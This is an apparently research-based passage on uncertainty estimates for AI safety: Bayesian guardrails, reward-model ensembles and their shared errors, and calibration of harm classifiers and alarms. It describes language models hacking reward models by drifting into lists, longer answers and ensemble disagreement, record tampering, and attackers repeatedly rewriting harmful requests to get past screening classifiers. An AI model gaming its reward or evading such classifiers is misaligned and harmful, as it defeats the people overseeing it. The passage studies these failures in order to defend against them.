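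The rules with α keep theories in the same way as the imitator. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ their estimate never falls below the true chance of harm. This holds at every N and without independent examples, so safety requires the true theory to be among those considered but does not require the posterior to concentrate. Slow concentration makes the guardrail refuse harmless actions, because pessimistic theories remain plausible for longer. If an approximate posterior collapses too early, it may drop the true theory, and the guarantee no longer holds.

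Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, because the 1,024 possible reward vectors had equal prior probability, and the guardrail is overcautious at values that low. With larger values, its estimates of the chance of an explosion were too high for most actions, but usually too low for actions whose true chance was 50%.

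No amount of ordinary data can separate some theories. For example, one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when someone records harm. Both fit equally well as long as the records are accurate, and they differ only in their predictions about actions that would corrupt the records. A guardrail with a small enough α probably keeps both theories. It can then block tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm, whereas a guardrail that keeps only the most probable theory might allow it.

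### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Training pushes the language model towards high scores, which it can also reach by exploiting the reward model's errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models could reduce it by lowering the scores of answers on which its members disagree.

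Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, and in some runs randomly reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

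In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the large model's score by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation with both kinds of label, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

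When trained to maximise the mean score, the language model exploited disagreement between ensemble members. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold under this training, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each set were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons but disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation produced, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

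For summaries of online posts, the largest models gave these results in best-of-n sampling:

| Reward model | Share of summaries that beat the original model's |
|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90% |

The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model also preferred the ensembles' choices but detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

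Even the ensemble members with different pretraining shared errors. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, leaving no disagreement to penalise.

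### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the limits of this approach. Let q be the true quality of an answer and write the score from judge j as

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where c is an error that all the judges share and u_j is the judge's own independent error. With J judges,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

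The shared error c does not appear in the disagreement. It also can't be recovered from the scores in any other way, because raising q and lowering c by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. Language-model ensembles have the same problem, and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measures how much of their error stays hidden.

In one of their audits, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. If someone picks the best of K answers by the mean score, the score exceeds the true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error and the errors are Gaussian. With judges whose individual errors have variance 1, this gives:

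| Judges | Limit for K = 32 | Limit for K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 2.8 |

A larger search can therefore undo the benefit of any number of extra judges.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem from a small language model. The ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, and overstated quality less. No method of combining the scores, including a penalty for disagreement, clearly beat the plain mean. This weakens the case for the conservative rules of Coste and colleagues, but the test covered only 120 problems and used a much smaller search than theirs.

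*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the language model that best fits the biased average reward. Methods that rely on uncertainty alone have to assume there is no such bias. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that the error in the reward is at most some function of the measured uncertainty. The list answers suggest that this assumption can fail, because the ensemble members agreed on a feature that people had not preferred.

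### Which uncertainty estimates work for reward models?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four uncertainty estimators: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer on frozen features. It counts a preference as confident if the score intervals of the two answers don't overlap, and rates methods higher if their correct preferences are confident and their wrong ones are not.

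No estimator was consistently best. The underlying language model's size and earlier training mattered most, and the two methods with frozen features improved greatly when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. They did not test the estimates inside reinforcement learning, where the answers move away from the training data.

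The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings. Its standard deviation for an answer with features z is

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers and λ sets the strength of the prior. As in linear regression, this standard deviation falls as 1/√N in the directions that the comparisons explore, even if the model has learned the wrong preferences.

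Reward models have their own non-identifiability, because training on comparisons determines only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the training loss unchanged. One ensemble member may score a pair of answers 3 and 1, and another 13 and 11. Their scores imply the same preference, but the gap between the raw scores suggests strong disagreement, and more comparisons would not remove that gap. Both *RewardUQ* and Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero.

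*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a reward model's uncertainty to decide which comparisons to send to a stronger language model. This gave higher accuracy than sending the same number of comparisons at random. The judge also took longer on the uncertain comparisons, which suggests that they were harder. But this method can't correct the reward model's confident mistakes, because it never sends them to the judge.

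### Classifiers that screen requests

Many AI services use a classifier to block requests for dangerous help. None of these experiments tested such a classifier on new kinds of request, so their results apply to it only by analogy. A harmful request disguised in an unfamiliar way resembles the airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, and every member of an ensemble may classify it as harmless with high confidence.

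Good calibration on ordinary traffic doesn't protect against this. Suppose that 1% of ordinary requests with a harm score of 0.01 are harmful, so the classifier is well calibrated at that score. If an attacker rewrites harmful requests until they score 0.01, those requests have the same score but are all harmful. This repeated rewriting is also a form of best-of-K search, and averaging several classifiers wouldn't remove the errors they share, just as it doesn't in reward models. To measure the risk, a developer needs labelled requests of the new kind, including some rewritten to get past the classifier.

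### Practices that the evidence supports

Engineers should reset the alarm threshold every time they retrain or resize a network, because its uncertainty estimates can shrink without detection getting worse, as in Kirsch's experiments. They should set the new threshold using familiar inputs that the network did not train on, since uncertainty is often lower on training inputs. If they use 1,000 such inputs and aim for 5% false alarms, the false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

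Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate. The engineer computes the scores of m held-out familiar inputs, sorts them from smallest to largest, and sets the threshold to the score at position (1 − a)(m + 1), rounded up, where a is the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 inputs and a = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. If a new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the score can't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't ensure that the alarm will catch unfamiliar ones. It also no longer holds once the distribution of familiar inputs changes.

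The choice of score therefore matters more than the calibration. Khan and Šiljak recommend Cao and Bansal's method, which applies conformal inference to the observed prediction error instead of disagreement. Successive steps of one robot run are not independent, so an engineer could calibrate on the largest error in each run rather than on every step. The alarm would still respond only after an error is observed, so it can't prevent an irreversible first mistake.

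For reward models, the equivalent is to check scores against an outside measure of quality, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A second judge is a weaker check. Afrin and Shihab found that the rank correlation between two judges from different model families was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests. Random errors in the outside measure are also indistinguishable from an error that all the ensemble's judges share. Two outside measures with independent errors can correct for this, but with 80 pairs of answers the resulting guarantee was too loose to be useful, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

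If the uncertainty comes from a gap in the training data, the engineer needs examples from the unfamiliar source. In Young's noiseless hidden-bit problem, one such example removed uncertainty that no amount of familiar data could reduce. Cohen and colleagues' imitator collects these examples automatically by requesting them where its models disagree. But disagreement doesn't reveal an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. The engineer should therefore spend part of the labelling budget on a random sample from the new source. If a shared error affects 5% of the source's outputs, 60 random examples have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it affects 1%, the engineer needs about 300 for the same chance.
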